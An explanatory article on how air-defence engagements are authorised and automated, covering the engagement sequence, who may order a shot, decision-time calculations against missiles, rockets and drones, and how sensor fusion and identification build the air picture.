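# Human authorisation and automation in air-defence engagement decisions

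## What happens between detecting an air threat and firing at it?

Air defence protects people, bases, ships and cities against attack by aircraft, missiles, rockets and drones. Passive air defence includes camouflage, shelters and warning sirens. Active air defence destroys the attacker in flight, mainly with guns and guided missiles. Guns were the main weapon until the 1950s, when guided missiles replaced them at all but the shortest ranges. A modern system connects its weapons to radars and to computers that calculate where an object is, where it is going and which weapon could reach it.

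Some air-defence systems can fire without a person approving the individual shot. Armed forces disagree about when to use that ability. An engagement is the whole process of assigning a weapon to a target, firing it and judging the result. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing that this process involves several decisions, some of which people make hours before the target appears.

The U.S. Army's manual *Air and Missile Defense Operations* (2020) divides the work into surveillance, detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapons assignment, engagement, and assessment. The Army has since issued a 2025 edition, which puts more weight on distributed and networked operations, according to *Development Trend of U.S. Army Air and Missile Defense Operations* (Zhang and Yu, 2026). *Defensive Counter-Air Operations* (Schmidt and Pronk, 2021) uses find, fix, track,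 target, engage and assess. For drones, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements* (Grigoraș and Mușat) uses detect, identify, decide and defeat. The lists follow the same order but differ on where permission to fire belongs. Schmidt and Pronk place the final approval under "target", while the Army treats "engage" as an order in its own right.

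### One object, step by step

Suppose a battery of Patriot, an American long-range missile system, is guarding an airbase. A small crew runs its radar and launchers from a control station. The radar detects something flying low and fast towards the base. It could be a cruise missile or a friendly jet returning with a broken radio.

Detection is almost entirely automated. The radar sweeps the sky, and software picks out echoes that might be aircraft or missiles. Schmidt and Pronk explain that modern radars concentrate their search where a target is most likely to be and handle only objects within an expected range of height, speed, agility and radar reflection. The human role comes earlier, when planners choose where to put the radar and which way to point it. That choice matters a good deal for Patriot, because its radar covers a sector instead of the full circle.

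The computer then links successive detections into a track, its running record of one object's position, speed, course and assumed identity. It predicts where the object will go next and merges other sensors' reports of the same object. One crew member is responsible for keeping this air picture clear, often alongside other jobs when the pace allows.

Identification is harder because it involves determining what type of object it is, whether it is real or a decoy, and whose it is. The system sends a coded radio question, known as IFF (identification, friend or foe), to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. It can also compare the flight path with the corridors, heights and times that friendly pilots have orders to use. The object in the example gives no reply. This does not prove that it is hostile, since a friendly aircraft's transponder can fail or carry the wrong code. Yet the U.S.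 Army includes the lack of a proper friendly code among its examples of grounds on which commanders may declare an aircraft hostile, along with attacking or appearing to be about to attack. Ballistic missiles are easier to identify because they follow a distinctive arc, on which the Army bases its rules for them.

Identification authority is the Army's term for the right to change a detected object's label from "unknown" to "hostile". The Army normally keeps this authority at the highest level of command that can manage the battle, though short-range units usually receive it themselves. It is separate from the right to order a shot and may well be more consequential, because the label is taken as given in every later step.

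The next step is threat evaluation and weapon assignment. The computer estimates the object's target, impact point and arrival time, then proposes a launcher and, if the missile needs one, a radar to guide it. People influence these proposals beforehand by listing the sites to defend and setting how many interceptors the system may fire at each attacker. During the fight, the crew can accept or change the proposal.

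Someone must then authorise the shot, unless someone has already done so. In the U.S. Army, Patriot crews usually receive orders to engage aircraft from a higher headquarters, by voice and data link. The person who approves the shot in the example is therefore probably well away from the battery, looking at the same track on another screen.

Human control can continue after a missile is fired. The U.S. Army has an emergency order, "hold fire", under which crews must stop even missiles already in flight from reaching the target if that is technically possible. A Patriot interceptor relies on its ground radar for guidance during at least part of its flight, but the Stinger, a small heat-seeking missile, steers itself from the moment it leaves the tube. Crews generally cannot stop a Stinger after launch, so their last chance to correct a mistake comes earlier than with a Patriot.

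Assessment closes the sequence: did the interceptor destroy the object, and should there be another shot? Either the operator or the system may judge this. How much the judgement matters depends on the method of fire that the commander has chosen:

- In shoot-look-shoot, the crew or system checks the first result before firing again, which saves interceptors but needs time.
- In a salvo, two missiles leave almost together because there is no time to look.
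- In ripple fire, two or more shots follow one another at set intervals.
- Under a heavy attack, a unit may fire once at each target and move straight on to the next, without regard to the result.

### Why defences come in layers

Schmidt and Pronk state that no single system can do all this against every air threat, and the reasons are physical. A long-range missile that can reach a high-altitude drone may lose a low one behind a hill, because terrain is more likely to hide the target the farther the missile has to travel. Radar may not detect a small drone until it is nearly overhead. Armed forces therefore layer systems that work at different heights and ranges.

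| Layer | Example | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier, high in the atmosphere and above it | THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) | Short- to intermediate-range ballistic missiles |
| Lower tier, long range | Patriot | Ballistic missiles near the end of their flight, cruise missiles, aircraft |
| Medium range | NASAMS | Aircraft and larger drones |
| Short range | Avenger, a vehicle carrying Stingers and a machine gun | Helicopters, low-flying aircraft, drones |
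| Last few kilometres or less | Land-based Phalanx, a rapid-firing 20-millimetre gun | Rockets, artillery shells, mortar rounds |

Israel has built a comparable layered defence, with Arrow against ballistic missiles, David's Sling in the middle and Iron Dome against short-range rockets. The short-range layer also includes lasers, which need a clear line of sight to the target.

The case for a second layer of defence rests mostly on probability. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) argues for defence in depth against ballistic missiles because it allows several engagements, each of which raises the odds of success. If two layers each stop 70 per cent of what reaches them, and their failures are independent, 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3) gets through. That would just meet the U.S. Army's example goal of less than 10 per cent "leakage". The UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Air Defence*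 (2003), British doctrine until 2019, treated complete security against air attack as impractical and made the number of layers depend on factors such as the available weapons and warning time.

Assuming that the layers are independent is optimistic, though, because layers that share an air picture also share its mistakes. If someone has wrongly marked a friendly jet as hostile, a second layer increases the risk that the defence will shoot it down.

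Not every object passes through every layer. A mortar round, for instance, never climbs high enough for THAAD to engage it. Where layers do overlap, the U.S. Army has one system engage while the others monitor the attempt and determine whether they also need to engage. A fire control officer at a higher headquarters coordinates the upper and lower tiers. If the object survives, the next layer inwards starts its own engagement, with its own weapon, less time and often a different person in charge. For example, the U.S. Air Force assigns defence against rockets, artillery and mortars to the ground commander instead of the area air defence commander, who runs the wider air defence.

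### Who may order a shot

Engagement authority is the right to order a weapon fired. A joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, holds it and can delegate it down a chain of commanders. How far down depends largely on how much time there is to respond. There isn't time to send a request to fire at a small drone or a rocket up the chain and wait for an answer, so the U.S. Army delegates those decisions to the lowest level that the rules allow. In an intense air battle, the leader of a single Avenger team may hold the authority. Under Army doctrine, a commander who delegates the decision is still responsible for it.

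Whoever holds the authority acts within rules of engagement, which are orders stating when a unit may use force and against what. For air defence these include the criteria for calling something hostile, the right of self-defence and a standing order known as the weapon control status. There are three:

- **Weapons hold:** units fire only in self-defence or on a specific order from above.
- **Weapons tight:** units fire only at targets identified as hostile. The Army regards this as the normal status.
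- **Weapons free:** units may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

Weapons tight and weapons free differ only in how they treat unknowns. While the silent object approaching the airbase remains "unknown", it can be engaged under weapons free but not under weapons tight. The protection weapons tight gives depends on the criteria for classifying a track as hostile. If missing IFF replies are enough, a friendly pilot with a dead transponder is in danger under either status.

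### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

People who debate automated weapons usually sort them by three labels. A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve each shot, *on the loop* when the system fires by itself and a person can veto, and *out of the loop* when nobody has a practical chance to intervene.

Grigoraș and Mușat use these labels to argue for more automation against drones. They say operators of current counter-drone systems examine each radar track by hand and activate each weapon separately, which a swarm can exploit. They would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and would consider full autonomy where firing carries little risk or the threat is severe. People would keep the authority to identify targets. The out-of-the-loop system they describe can fire by itself at a target whose identity a person has already confirmed.

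That last arrangement fits none of the labels well. It is labelled "out" even though a person has made what is arguably the main decision. The article bases its argument on doctrine, without a trial, and overstates the case when it describes automatic interception as "completely free of human error". If the person confirmed the wrong identity, the machine would act on that error faster. The picture of laborious manual control also doesn't hold for air defence in general. The U.S. Army has an "engage hold" order, for Patriot and THAAD only, to stop the system from automatically engaging a particular target while it runs in automatic mode.

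Labels such as "human in the loop" describe a whole weapon, but human control over it can differ from one shot to the next. A person can approve or forbid a single shot. A commander can also set the weapon control status for a zone, a type of aircraft or a period of time, and can require permission from different ranks to fire at ballistic missiles, drones, aeroplanes and helicopters. A commander might, for example, set weapons free against ballistic missiles for the night, tight against aircraft, and hold inside the corridor that friendly jets will use between two and three o'clock. There is then a human in the loop for a jet in the corridor, but for a ballistic missile at four in the morning, the human decision may be several hours old and the person who made it asleep. A useful description has to include what the person decided, which objects the decision covered, and how long before the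 shot it was made.

### Two ways to be wrong

All of these controls manage two errors. The defence can fire at something it should have spared, such as an airliner or one of its own aircraft, or it can fail to fire at a real threat, which then hits what the defence was protecting. Attacking one's own or allied forces is called friendly fire or fratricide.

With the information held constant, reducing one error increases the other. The U.S. Army makes the exchange fairly openly in its modes of control. Under centralised control a fire unit must ask permission for each target, which lowers the chance of hitting a friendly aircraft. Under decentralised control the higher headquarters steps in only by exception, which raises the chance of engaging an enemy as soon as it comes within range. (There is a third mode, "autonomous operations", but the word has nothing to do with computers. It means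 that a unit has lost all contact with its headquarters and that its commander must decide alone, under the existing rules.)

A little algebra shows what sets the balance. Let *p* be the probability that an object is hostile, *W* the harm of shooting down something that should have been spared, and *M* the harm of letting a real threat through. Firing carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*W*, and holding fire carries *pM*. Firing is the lesser evil when

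*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

The threshold is 10 per cent if a missed threat would be nine times as bad as a wrongful shot, and 90 per cent if the reverse is true. The formula leaves out the price of the interceptor and the chance that it misses, and no crew works it through in combat, but it explains much of what forces do. An object on a ballistic missile's arc is very probably hostile and has nobody aboard, so commanders can use permissive rules. A silent aircraft near a civil air route may be civilian and have people aboard, so the rules need to be stricter. The balance also changes during a war. The UK Ministry of Defence expected forces to start with air policing and selective engagement under strict rules, then shift towards destroying as many attackers as possible as a conflict escalated.

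Layered defences also change the calculation. If a crew holds fire when there is another layer behind it, someone else may still stop the object, which makes *M* smaller and waiting more reasonable. The crew of the last gun before the target has no such backup, and it also has the least time to identify the object.

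## How much time is there to decide?

A crew's time runs from the moment a sensor first detects an object to the last moment at which launching an interceptor would still be useful. Some of that time passes before anyone can decide anything, because the system needs several detections to form a track. The remainder is the decision window:

*D* = (*R* − *r*) / *v* − *r* / *u* − *t*

Here *R* is the distance at which the radar first detects the object, *r* is the distance at which the defence wants to hit it, *v* is the object's speed, *u* is the interceptor's average speed, and *t* is the time needed to form a track. The formula assumes that the object flies straight at the defender at a constant speed.

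The first term is the time the object takes to reach the interception point. The interceptor's flight time to that point must be subtracted from it. If a missile is a minute away, the crew therefore has less than a minute to decide, and a slower interceptor leaves even less time. A laser beam arrives almost at once, but it must stay on the target long enough to take effect, and this dwell time replaces flight time in the calculation. Identification, threat evaluation and approval must all fit within *D*.

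### A missile coming over the horizon

Cruise missiles that fly high use less fuel but are easier to detect, according to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001). The curve of the Earth hides missiles flying close to the water from a ship's radar until late in their flight. The radar horizon in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂), where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. 3roam's *Radio Horizon Calculator (with Examples)* gives this formula for radio links, with a factor of 3.57 if the bending of the signal by the atmosphere is ignored.

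Suppose a ship's radar is 20 m above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 m. The radar can first detect the missile at about 27.6 km. An interceptor that averages 800 m/s needs 12.5 seconds to reach the planned intercept point, 10 km from the ship.

At 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, the missile takes 59 seconds to reach the interception point. Subtracting the interceptor's 12.5-second flight leaves the ship about 46 seconds. At 900 m/s, the missile takes just under 20 seconds, which leaves about 7. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the remaining time by a factor of more than six because the interceptor's flight time stays the same. In both cases, tracking and identifying the missile use up some of the remaining time.

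Seven seconds is probably too short even for a machine. The National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) assumed a reaction time of 8 seconds for a hypothetical surface-to-air missile system. A ship with that reaction time would be about a second too late to intercept at 10 km, even if nobody paused to think. Against the slower missile it would have about 38 seconds to spare, enough to recheck the IFF result and the flight path and perhaps to radio a question, though a reply might not come in time.

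An interceptor launched too late to meet the missile at 10 km can still meet it closer to the ship. In the fast case, each second of delay brings the interception about 420 m nearer. If human deliberation delayed the launch from 8 to 18 seconds after detection, the interception would move from 9.6 km to 5.4 km from the ship. Ousborne (1993), in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, warned that very short-range interceptions could shower the ship with debris. They also leave less time for a second shot.

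The 900 m/s missile is realistic. RANE's *The Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile Threat* (2008) describes a Russian design, the SS-N-27 "Sizzler", whose last stage flies some 20 feet above the sea and covers the final 10 miles in just over 20 seconds. Hypersonic missiles leave even less time. The U.S. Navy's 2021 call for research proposals, *Extending the Surveillance Horizon for Improved Ship Self-Defense Against Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, gives as little as 10 seconds between a low-flying missile's appearance above the horizon and its impact. The example ship's interceptor needs longer than that just to fly 10 km. To hit the missile at that distance, the ship would have to fire about six seconds before its radar could detect anything. Automating the decision would allow an interception somewhat farther from the hull, but it would not make one possible at 10 km.

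A crew can also lose some of the time it has. In 1987 an Iraqi Mirage jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate *Stark*. According to a timeline by Station HYPO, a naval history site, the first missile left the jet 22.5 nautical miles away, two minutes before impact. A lookout saw the launch but took it for a distant object on the surface. With a minute left, the officer in charge of the ship's weapons allowed the crew to arm the countermeasure launchers and put the Phalanx gun on standby. The lookout then reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to that officer. Two minutes is long compared with the examples above. But the window in the formula starts when a sensor detects the missile, and the crew can use it only once someone understands what the detection means.

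### A rocket on an arc

A rocket fired from land climbs into view early, and its path is easier to predict. Without air resistance, a rocket fired at 45 degrees to a range *X* flies for √(2*X*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². For 40 km, this is about 90 seconds. Real rockets take longer, at least partly because of air resistance. In The Times of Israel's *IDF officer lays out Code Red siren dilemmas*, Lieutenant Colonel Levi Itach of Israel's Home Front Command said a 40 km Grad rocket flies for two minutes.

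Suppose that forming a track takes 10 seconds, that the interceptor flies for 15, and that the defence wants to destroy the rocket at least 10 seconds before impact. (These are illustrative round numbers, not the performance of any particular system.) That leaves 55 of the 90 seconds for the decision. A rocket fired from 10 km away flies for half as long, about 45 seconds, but leaves only 10 for the decision, because tracking, interception and the safety margin still take 35. At 5 km the whole flight lasts 32 seconds, which is less than those 35, so there is no time for a decision.

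Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan had "just seconds" to take cover from mortars, artillery and rockets, according to the U.S. Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*. The Army responded by putting Phalanx guns on the bases, which keeps the projectile's flight very short.

Waiting also improves the prediction of where a rocket will land, but it leaves less time to act. Itach explained that Israeli sensors first analyse the heat and direction of a launch to get a rough target area. Five seconds later, additional radars narrow that area, and it keeps shrinking as the rocket climbs, as does the time to respond. He was talking about when to sound sirens, but Iron Dome faces much the same trade-off, since it fires only at rockets that it predicts will land in a defended area. Once the sirens sound, people in Israel have 15 to 90 seconds to reach shelter, according to DW's *How Israel's air defense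 system works* and The Media Line's *Missile Barrage, Endless Sirens*.

### The price of thirty seconds

An intercontinental ballistic missile can take about 40 minutes to reach its target, but a defence can hit it before it releases its warhead only during the boost phase, while the engines are still burning. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts this phase at three to five minutes for current missiles, though North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 probably burns for only about 170 seconds.

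For the Hwasong-18, the study assumes that remote sensors detect the launch after 30 seconds and that computers need another 15 seconds to work out where to send an interceptor. The interceptor must arrive within about 165 seconds of the missile's launch, which leaves it about two minutes to fly. The calculation includes no time for a human decision because it assumes the system fires almost automatically.

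The study uses "decision time" for any extra seconds after the first estimate of the missile's path. People could use them to check whether the launch is real, whether the missile is an intercontinental one, and whether the defence itself is working properly. An orbiting system can have such seconds if it has more interceptors:

| Attack | Interceptors in orbit, no decision time | Interceptors in orbit, 30 seconds to decide |
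|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| One solid-fuel Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s in quick succession | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s in quick succession | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The solid-fuel numbers more than double because 30 seconds is a quarter of the interceptor's flight time. With less time to fly, an interceptor has a shorter reach, and the area it can cover shrinks roughly with the square of that reach. The Hwasong-15 burns for nearly five minutes, so the same 30 seconds matter less.

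These estimates are low because they leave out Alaska and the northern parts of the coasts and the Midwest, and assume that every interceptor works. Frederick Lamb, the physicist who chaired the study, later gave higher figures for the continental United States. In *The "Golden Dome"*, Lamb (2026) estimated that allowing 30 seconds to assess the situation would require 4,000 interceptors for one solid-fuel missile and 40,000 for ten. Time for human judgement therefore adds to the cost of a missile shield, because it increases the number of interceptors needed.

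### Minutes each, but many at once

The next table compares the main threats. Some figures cover a whole flight and others only the part a defender can use, so the third column matters as much as the second.

| Threat | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mortar round, 2 to 5 km | About 20 to 32 seconds | Whole flight, calculated without air resistance at 45 degrees; steeper fire takes longer |
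| Rocket, 40 km | About 2 minutes | Whole flight, from The Times of Israel |
| Slow drone | 5 minutes | Detection at 15 km to arrival, calculated for 50 m/s (180 km/h) |
| Subsonic sea-skimming cruise missile | About 90 seconds | Horizon to impact, calculated for the example ship |
| Supersonic sea-skimming cruise missile | About 30 seconds | Horizon to impact, calculated for the example ship |
| Hypersonic cruise missile at low altitude | As little as 10 seconds | Horizon to impact, from the U.S. Navy |
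| Regional ballistic missile | Several minutes | Time for a warship to detect, track and launch, from the U.S. Navy |
| Intercontinental missile, boost phase | 3 to 5 minutes, less for some solid-fuel types | Engine burn, from the American Physical Society |

If the radar detects the slow drone at 15 km and the defence wants to hit it at 3 km with the same 800 m/s interceptor, the crew has almost four minutes, minus the time needed to form a track. In four minutes, a person can study a camera image, call a neighbouring unit and change their mind. However, the radar may not detect the drone at that range, which would leave less time.

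Suppose 50 drones arrive together. One operator who needs 20 seconds for each can decide on 11 before the window closes. To decide on all 50, the operator would have to spend less than five seconds on each, less time than the example ship has against a supersonic missile. Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, describes navies facing this kind of attack, in which cheap drones overwhelm a defence by numbers.

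Spacing the drones out helps less than one might expect. If a new one appears every 10 seconds and each decision takes 20, the operator falls another 10 seconds behind with every drone, and the 23rd decision is the first to come too late. In theory, a second operator would solve this if the two divided the tracks cleanly and neither got tired, but that seems a lot to assume a third of the way through a long night.

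Rockets can create the same problem, with less time to decide on each. An Iron Dome operator named Elisha told Israel Today that when many rockets arrive at once, the crew must choose "in a flash" which to shoot down, because interceptors wasted on stray rockets will not be available for the ones heading towards towns. The limit in such an attack is the crew's attention, so a longer warning of each rocket helps only to a degree.

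### What buys time

The most direct way to extend a radar's horizon is to raise the radar. Based on geometry alone, a radar on an aircraft 3,000 m above the example ship could detect the 5 m-high missile at about 235 km. Against the 900 m/s missile, the window would grow from 7 seconds to nearly four minutes. That is an upper limit, because the radar must still pick out a small object against the sea. The U.S. Navy wants airborne radar for this purpose but calls tracking hypersonic missiles extremely challenging, partly because a layer of hot, electrically charged gas around the missile may mask the radar echo.

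The Navy already has a network that lets a ship fire at missiles beyond its own horizon using data from an aircraft such as the E-2D Hawkeye, according to Warrior Maven's *Navy Weapon Destroys Anti-Ship Cruise Missile*. This requires a working data link and an aircraft in the air whenever an attack might come, with others ready to relieve it. If the aircraft or the link fails, the ship is again limited to its own horizon of 27.6 km.

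Early-warning satellites detect the hot exhaust of a large missile soon after launch. A defence that intercepts after the boost phase can then use the 20 to 30 minutes that an intercontinental warhead spends coasting through space. During that time the warhead may be travelling among discarded rocket parts and decoys, which makes it harder for the crew to identify. These satellites are much less useful against a small propeller drone.

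Another option is to shorten the interceptor's flight. In the fast-missile example, doubling the interceptor's average speed to 1,600 m/s adds about six seconds to the window, nearly doubling it. But faster interceptors tend to be bigger, and a warship's launch tubes limit their size. Moving the launchers forward also shortens the flight, but it brings them within the enemy's reach. For ships or drones trying to intercept a Hwasong-15 in its boost phase, the American Physical Society found that allowing 30 seconds to decide would take about 120 km off the radius of the area from which a fast interceptor could reach the missile. Much of that area was already too close to North Korea's air defences, or over China.

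Deciding beforehand how to respond to threats uses almost none of the time available during an attack. Ousborne recommended that operators manage a ship's weapons through pre-established doctrine instead of trying to react to each threat as it appears. But whoever writes the rule has never seen the object it will apply to. As with ballistic missiles, that matters little for an object flying towards a warship at 900 m/s and 5 m above the waves, since almost nothing harmless flies that way. It matters more for a silent aircraft near a coast, where Ousborne noted that dense commercial air traffic makes it harder to tell hostile, neutral and friendly tracks apart.

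## How do many sensors produce one air picture?

Rules written before an attack apply to tracks, which are estimates, and one radar can rarely produce a good track. Bath (2002), in *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking*, explains that echoes fade, terrain blocks the beam, and the weather, the sea and enemy countermeasures add spurious signals. A single ship, aircraft or land unit therefore cannot usually build a complete air picture.

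Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into one set of tracks. The software converts the reports to a common coordinate system and time reference, works out which report belongs to which track, updates each track's position and speed, and merges tracks that turn out to follow the same object. It repeats these steps as new reports arrive, building on the existing tracks, so an error caused by one report can persist through later updates.

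### A common map and clock

A radar measures an object's distance and direction from itself. To put the object on a shared map, the software needs to know where the radar was, which way it was pointing and when it took the measurement. If a radar's north reference is off by 0.1 degrees, an object 100 km away appears about 175 m to one side. If its clock is wrong by one second, an aircraft flying at 300 m/s appears 300 m ahead of or behind its true position. A second radar without these faults would put the aircraft somewhere else, and the software might show one aircraft as two.

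The U.S. Navy corrects such misalignments with a process called gridlock, which uses measurements from a ship's own sensors and from those of other ships. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), by staff of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes the Navy network that relies on gridlock. Each unit carries a caesium clock, and the network keeps the clocks within microseconds of one another. In a few microseconds, even a missile flying at 900 m/s moves only a few millimetres. The U.S. Army has people check that timing data match satellite time, and one of its generals told Defense News he wanted to relieve them of this task.

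### What averaging gains

Suppose two radars measure the distance to the same aircraft. The first has a typical error (standard deviation) of 100 m and reports 10,000 m. The second has a typical error of 50 m and reports 10,200 m. Averaging the two readings equally gives a typical error of about 56 m, which is worse than using the second radar alone.

A better method weights each report by one over the square of its error. The second radar then counts four times as much as the first, and the estimate is

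0.2 × 10,000 + 0.8 × 10,200 = 10,160 m.

If the two errors are independent, the error of this estimate is

1 / √(1/100² + 1/50²) ≈ 45 m.

The poorer radar still helps, though not by much.

The Kalman filter, the standard method for updating tracks, applies the same idea over time. It treats the track's predicted position as one measurement and the new report as the other:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (report − prediction), where *K* = *P*² / (*P*² + *R*²).

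*P* is the error in the prediction and *R* is the error in the radar report. If *P* is 100 m and *R* is 50 m, *K* is 0.8, and the combined estimate has the same 45 m error as before. If the prediction is much more accurate than the radar, *K* is close to zero and a stray report barely moves the track. Real filters do this for position and velocity in three dimensions, using matrices instead of single numbers.

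Between reports, the filter projects the track forwards, usually in a straight line, and the error grows because the object may turn. An aircraft that accelerates at 2 g can be about 40 m from its predicted position after 2 seconds and nearly 2 km away after 14. Bath compares these two intervals using a radar that measures every 2 seconds and a network that can pass on a track only every 12, so the receiving ship may have to project the track forwards for 14. The longer interval makes the track's region of uncertainty three times as wide for a radar with an error of about 370 m and five times as wide for one with an error of about 9 m, so a slow network reduces the more accurate radar's precision by a larger factor.

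Accuracy also depends on where the radars are. A modern radar can measure distance to within about 6 m but measures direction much less precisely, so the region where the object might be is thin along the beam and wide across it. A second radar off to the side produces a region that crosses the first. Bath estimates that combining the two can shrink the uncertainty by a factor of ten or more, provided the software has precise values for the shape and orientation of both regions.

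### When the precision is false

The 45 m figure is correct only if the radars' errors are independent. If both radars share a 40 m error, perhaps from a faulty common reference, averaging reduces only the rest. The true error of the combined estimate is then about 50 m, no better than the second radar alone, but the filter still reports 45 m. Adding more radars that share this error widens the gap, because the reported error keeps falling towards zero while the true error cannot fall below 40 m.

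Counting a report twice has a similar effect. Suppose one ship sends a track to another, which merges it with its own data and sends it back. If the first ship treats the returned track as new evidence, it counts its own measurements again. If a single report with a 100 m error arrives by two routes, its error seems to be 71 m, and if it arrives by ten, 32 m. One remedy that Bath describes is to send short pieces of track, each built from a separate batch of measurements, so that no measurement is counted twice.

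The software can also lose an aircraft if the track's stated error is too small. It uses that error to judge whether a new report could belong to the track, so it rejects genuine reports of the aircraft.

### Which report belongs to which track?

Most radar detections look alike, so the software sorts them mainly by position. It first draws a gate around each track and ignores reports that fall outside it. In the version Bath describes, the software calculates two regions, one around the predicted position and one around the reported position, each containing the object's true position with, say, 99 per cent confidence. If the regions overlap, the report is a candidate for the track. For an object that flies straight, each region extends 2.6 times the typical error from its centre. With errors of 100 m and 50 m, a report up to 390 m from the prediction qualifies.

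Several reports may fall inside one gate, and one report may fall inside several. There are three common ways to deal with this.

**Nearest neighbour** assigns each report to the closest track. It is fast, but it can go wrong when aircraft fly close together. For example, two tracks on a line might have predicted positions of 0 m and 300 m, with new reports at 200 m and 500 m. The report at 200 m is closer to the second track. If the software pairs them, the first track has no report left within 390 m, and the report at 500 m may start a track for a third aircraft that does not exist. A better version compares complete sets of pairings. It would assign the report at 200 m to the first track and the report at 500 m to the second, each 200 m from the predicted position.

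Probabilistic data association calculates how likely each candidate sensor report is to come from the tracked object, then moves the track towards the reports' weighted average. This works well for a single aircraft among random false echoes, but when two aircraft fly in close formation, it can pull both tracks towards the empty space between them.

**Multiple-hypothesis tracking** keeps several explanations of the sensor reports until later reports show which is right. This takes more computation and delays the answer. If every radar sweep doubled the number of explanations, one would become 1,024 after ten sweeps, so the software has to keep discarding unlikely ones. Waiting is reasonable when a slow drone is minutes away, but a ship with a seven-second decision window may have to act on whichever explanation is most likely at the time.

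None of these methods removes the trade-off. With a wide gate or loose matching rules, the software may confuse two aircraft. If the aircraft cross paths, their tracks can swap, so that each continues with reports from the other aircraft. If the crew has already labelled one friendly and the other hostile, according to Bath, the defence guides its missile to the friendly aircraft, and the hostile one flies on under a friendly label.

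If the rules are too strict, one aircraft can appear as two tracks. The defence may then fire two salvos at it when one would do. Bath also says that operators often know from other sources that only one aircraft is there, and they gradually lose confidence in the picture when the computer shows two.

Echoes off the sea, land or weather can create phantom tracks, which correspond to no aircraft. When ships share all their tracks, each crew also sees the other ships' phantoms, so if ten ships each create two an hour, every crew sees 20 an hour. The Navy's engineers found that a rate of phantom tracks that was tolerable on one ship was often too high for a network, so they added more filtering.

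Fusion can reduce swaps if the software compares each new report with the combined track instead of with one sensor's track. In Bath's example, an airborne early-warning radar updates slowly and a ship's fire-control radar updates quickly. The fast radar keeps the combined track's uncertainty small, which can cut the likelihood of a swap by a factor of ten or more. But this depends on good alignment. If the software cannot remove a constant offset between the radars, building a separate track for each radar and matching the tracks afterwards may work better.

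### Position is not identity

Position measurements from a dozen radars may match to within a few metres without showing whose aircraft it is. Identifying it takes other evidence, such as an IFF reply, a flight plan, or behaviour. Because identities such as airliner and bomber are categories that can't be averaged, systems usually combine this evidence using Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each possible identity according to how well it explains the evidence.

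Take 1,000 unknown tracks, of which 5 per cent are hostile. Hostile aircraft never reply to IFF, and 10 per cent of friends fail to reply. ("Friends" here includes everyone who is not hostile.)

| | Tracks | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 50 | 50 |
| Friendly | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 145 |

Of the 145 silent tracks, 50 are hostile, or about 34 per cent. Silence makes a track nearly seven times as likely to be hostile, but about two in three silent aircraft are still friendly. Under the earlier threshold for firing, silence alone would justify a shot only if a missed threat were at least 1.9 times as bad as a wrongful shot.

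Now suppose the interrogator, the device that sends the question, is broken. All 1,000 aircraft are silent, 50 of them are hostile, and the probability that a silent aircraft is hostile stays at 5 per cent. A missed threat would have to be 19 times as bad as a mistaken shot to justify firing. If the crew thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the interrogator is broken, that probability is about 22 per cent. If other aircraft that were replying a minute ago all fall silent together, the fault is probably in the interrogator.

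Repeating the interrogation helps less than it seems to, because a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder fails to reply every time. When dead transponders are the reason friendly aircraft don't reply, a second missed reply leaves the probability that the aircraft is hostile at 34 per cent. If each failure were independent of the last, two missed replies in a row would raise that probability to 84 per cent.

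The same caution applies to different kinds of evidence. Suppose 80 per cent of hostile aircraft and 10 per cent of friends fly outside the approved corridors. If an aircraft's position is independent of its IFF response, one that is both silent and outside a corridor has an 81 per cent probability of being hostile. But an electrical failure could disable both the transponder and the navigation equipment. If half of the silent friends are outside the corridors for this reason, the probability falls to 46 per cent. American forces have shot down aircraft that they had tracked but misidentified, including from the cruiser *Vincennes* in 1988, with Patriot in 2003 and from the cruiser *Gettysburg* in 2024.

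Drones also make identification harder. Grigoraș and Mușat distinguish electronic identification, which uses signals and known hostile traits, from procedural identification, which relies on agreed corridors, times and flight plans. They consider the electronic method more trustworthy because nobody has to see the aircraft. Procedural identification works only if friendly pilots and drone operators keep to the plan and the crew has the current version.

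### What units send each other

A network's design determines how much of the original evidence reaches the other units. Bath compares several options for a radar that measures distance, bearing and elevation:

| What the unit sends | Numbers per update | How it describes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw measurements | 6 | In full |
| A finished track | 33 | In full |
| A simplified track | 15 | In part |
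| Only the best unit's track | About 6 | One coarse index |

Sending raw measurements takes fewer numbers than sending a finished track because the recipient can calculate the track and its error itself. Raw measurements also work better for aircraft and cruise missiles, which may turn. Combining raw measurements from two identical radars doubles the update rate, which cuts the lag caused by a turn to a quarter, whereas averaging two finished tracks does not directly reduce that lag. The two methods are about equally accurate for an object coasting through space, which cannot turn, if the messages are the same length.

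Link 11 and Link 16, two widely used military data links, take the last option in the table. The units agree on which of them has the best track, and only that unit reports it. The others can use either that track or their own. This needs very little radio capacity, but it loses the benefit of averaging. Bath warned in 2002 that combining incomplete pictures over such links caused considerable confusion, including dangerous misidentifications.

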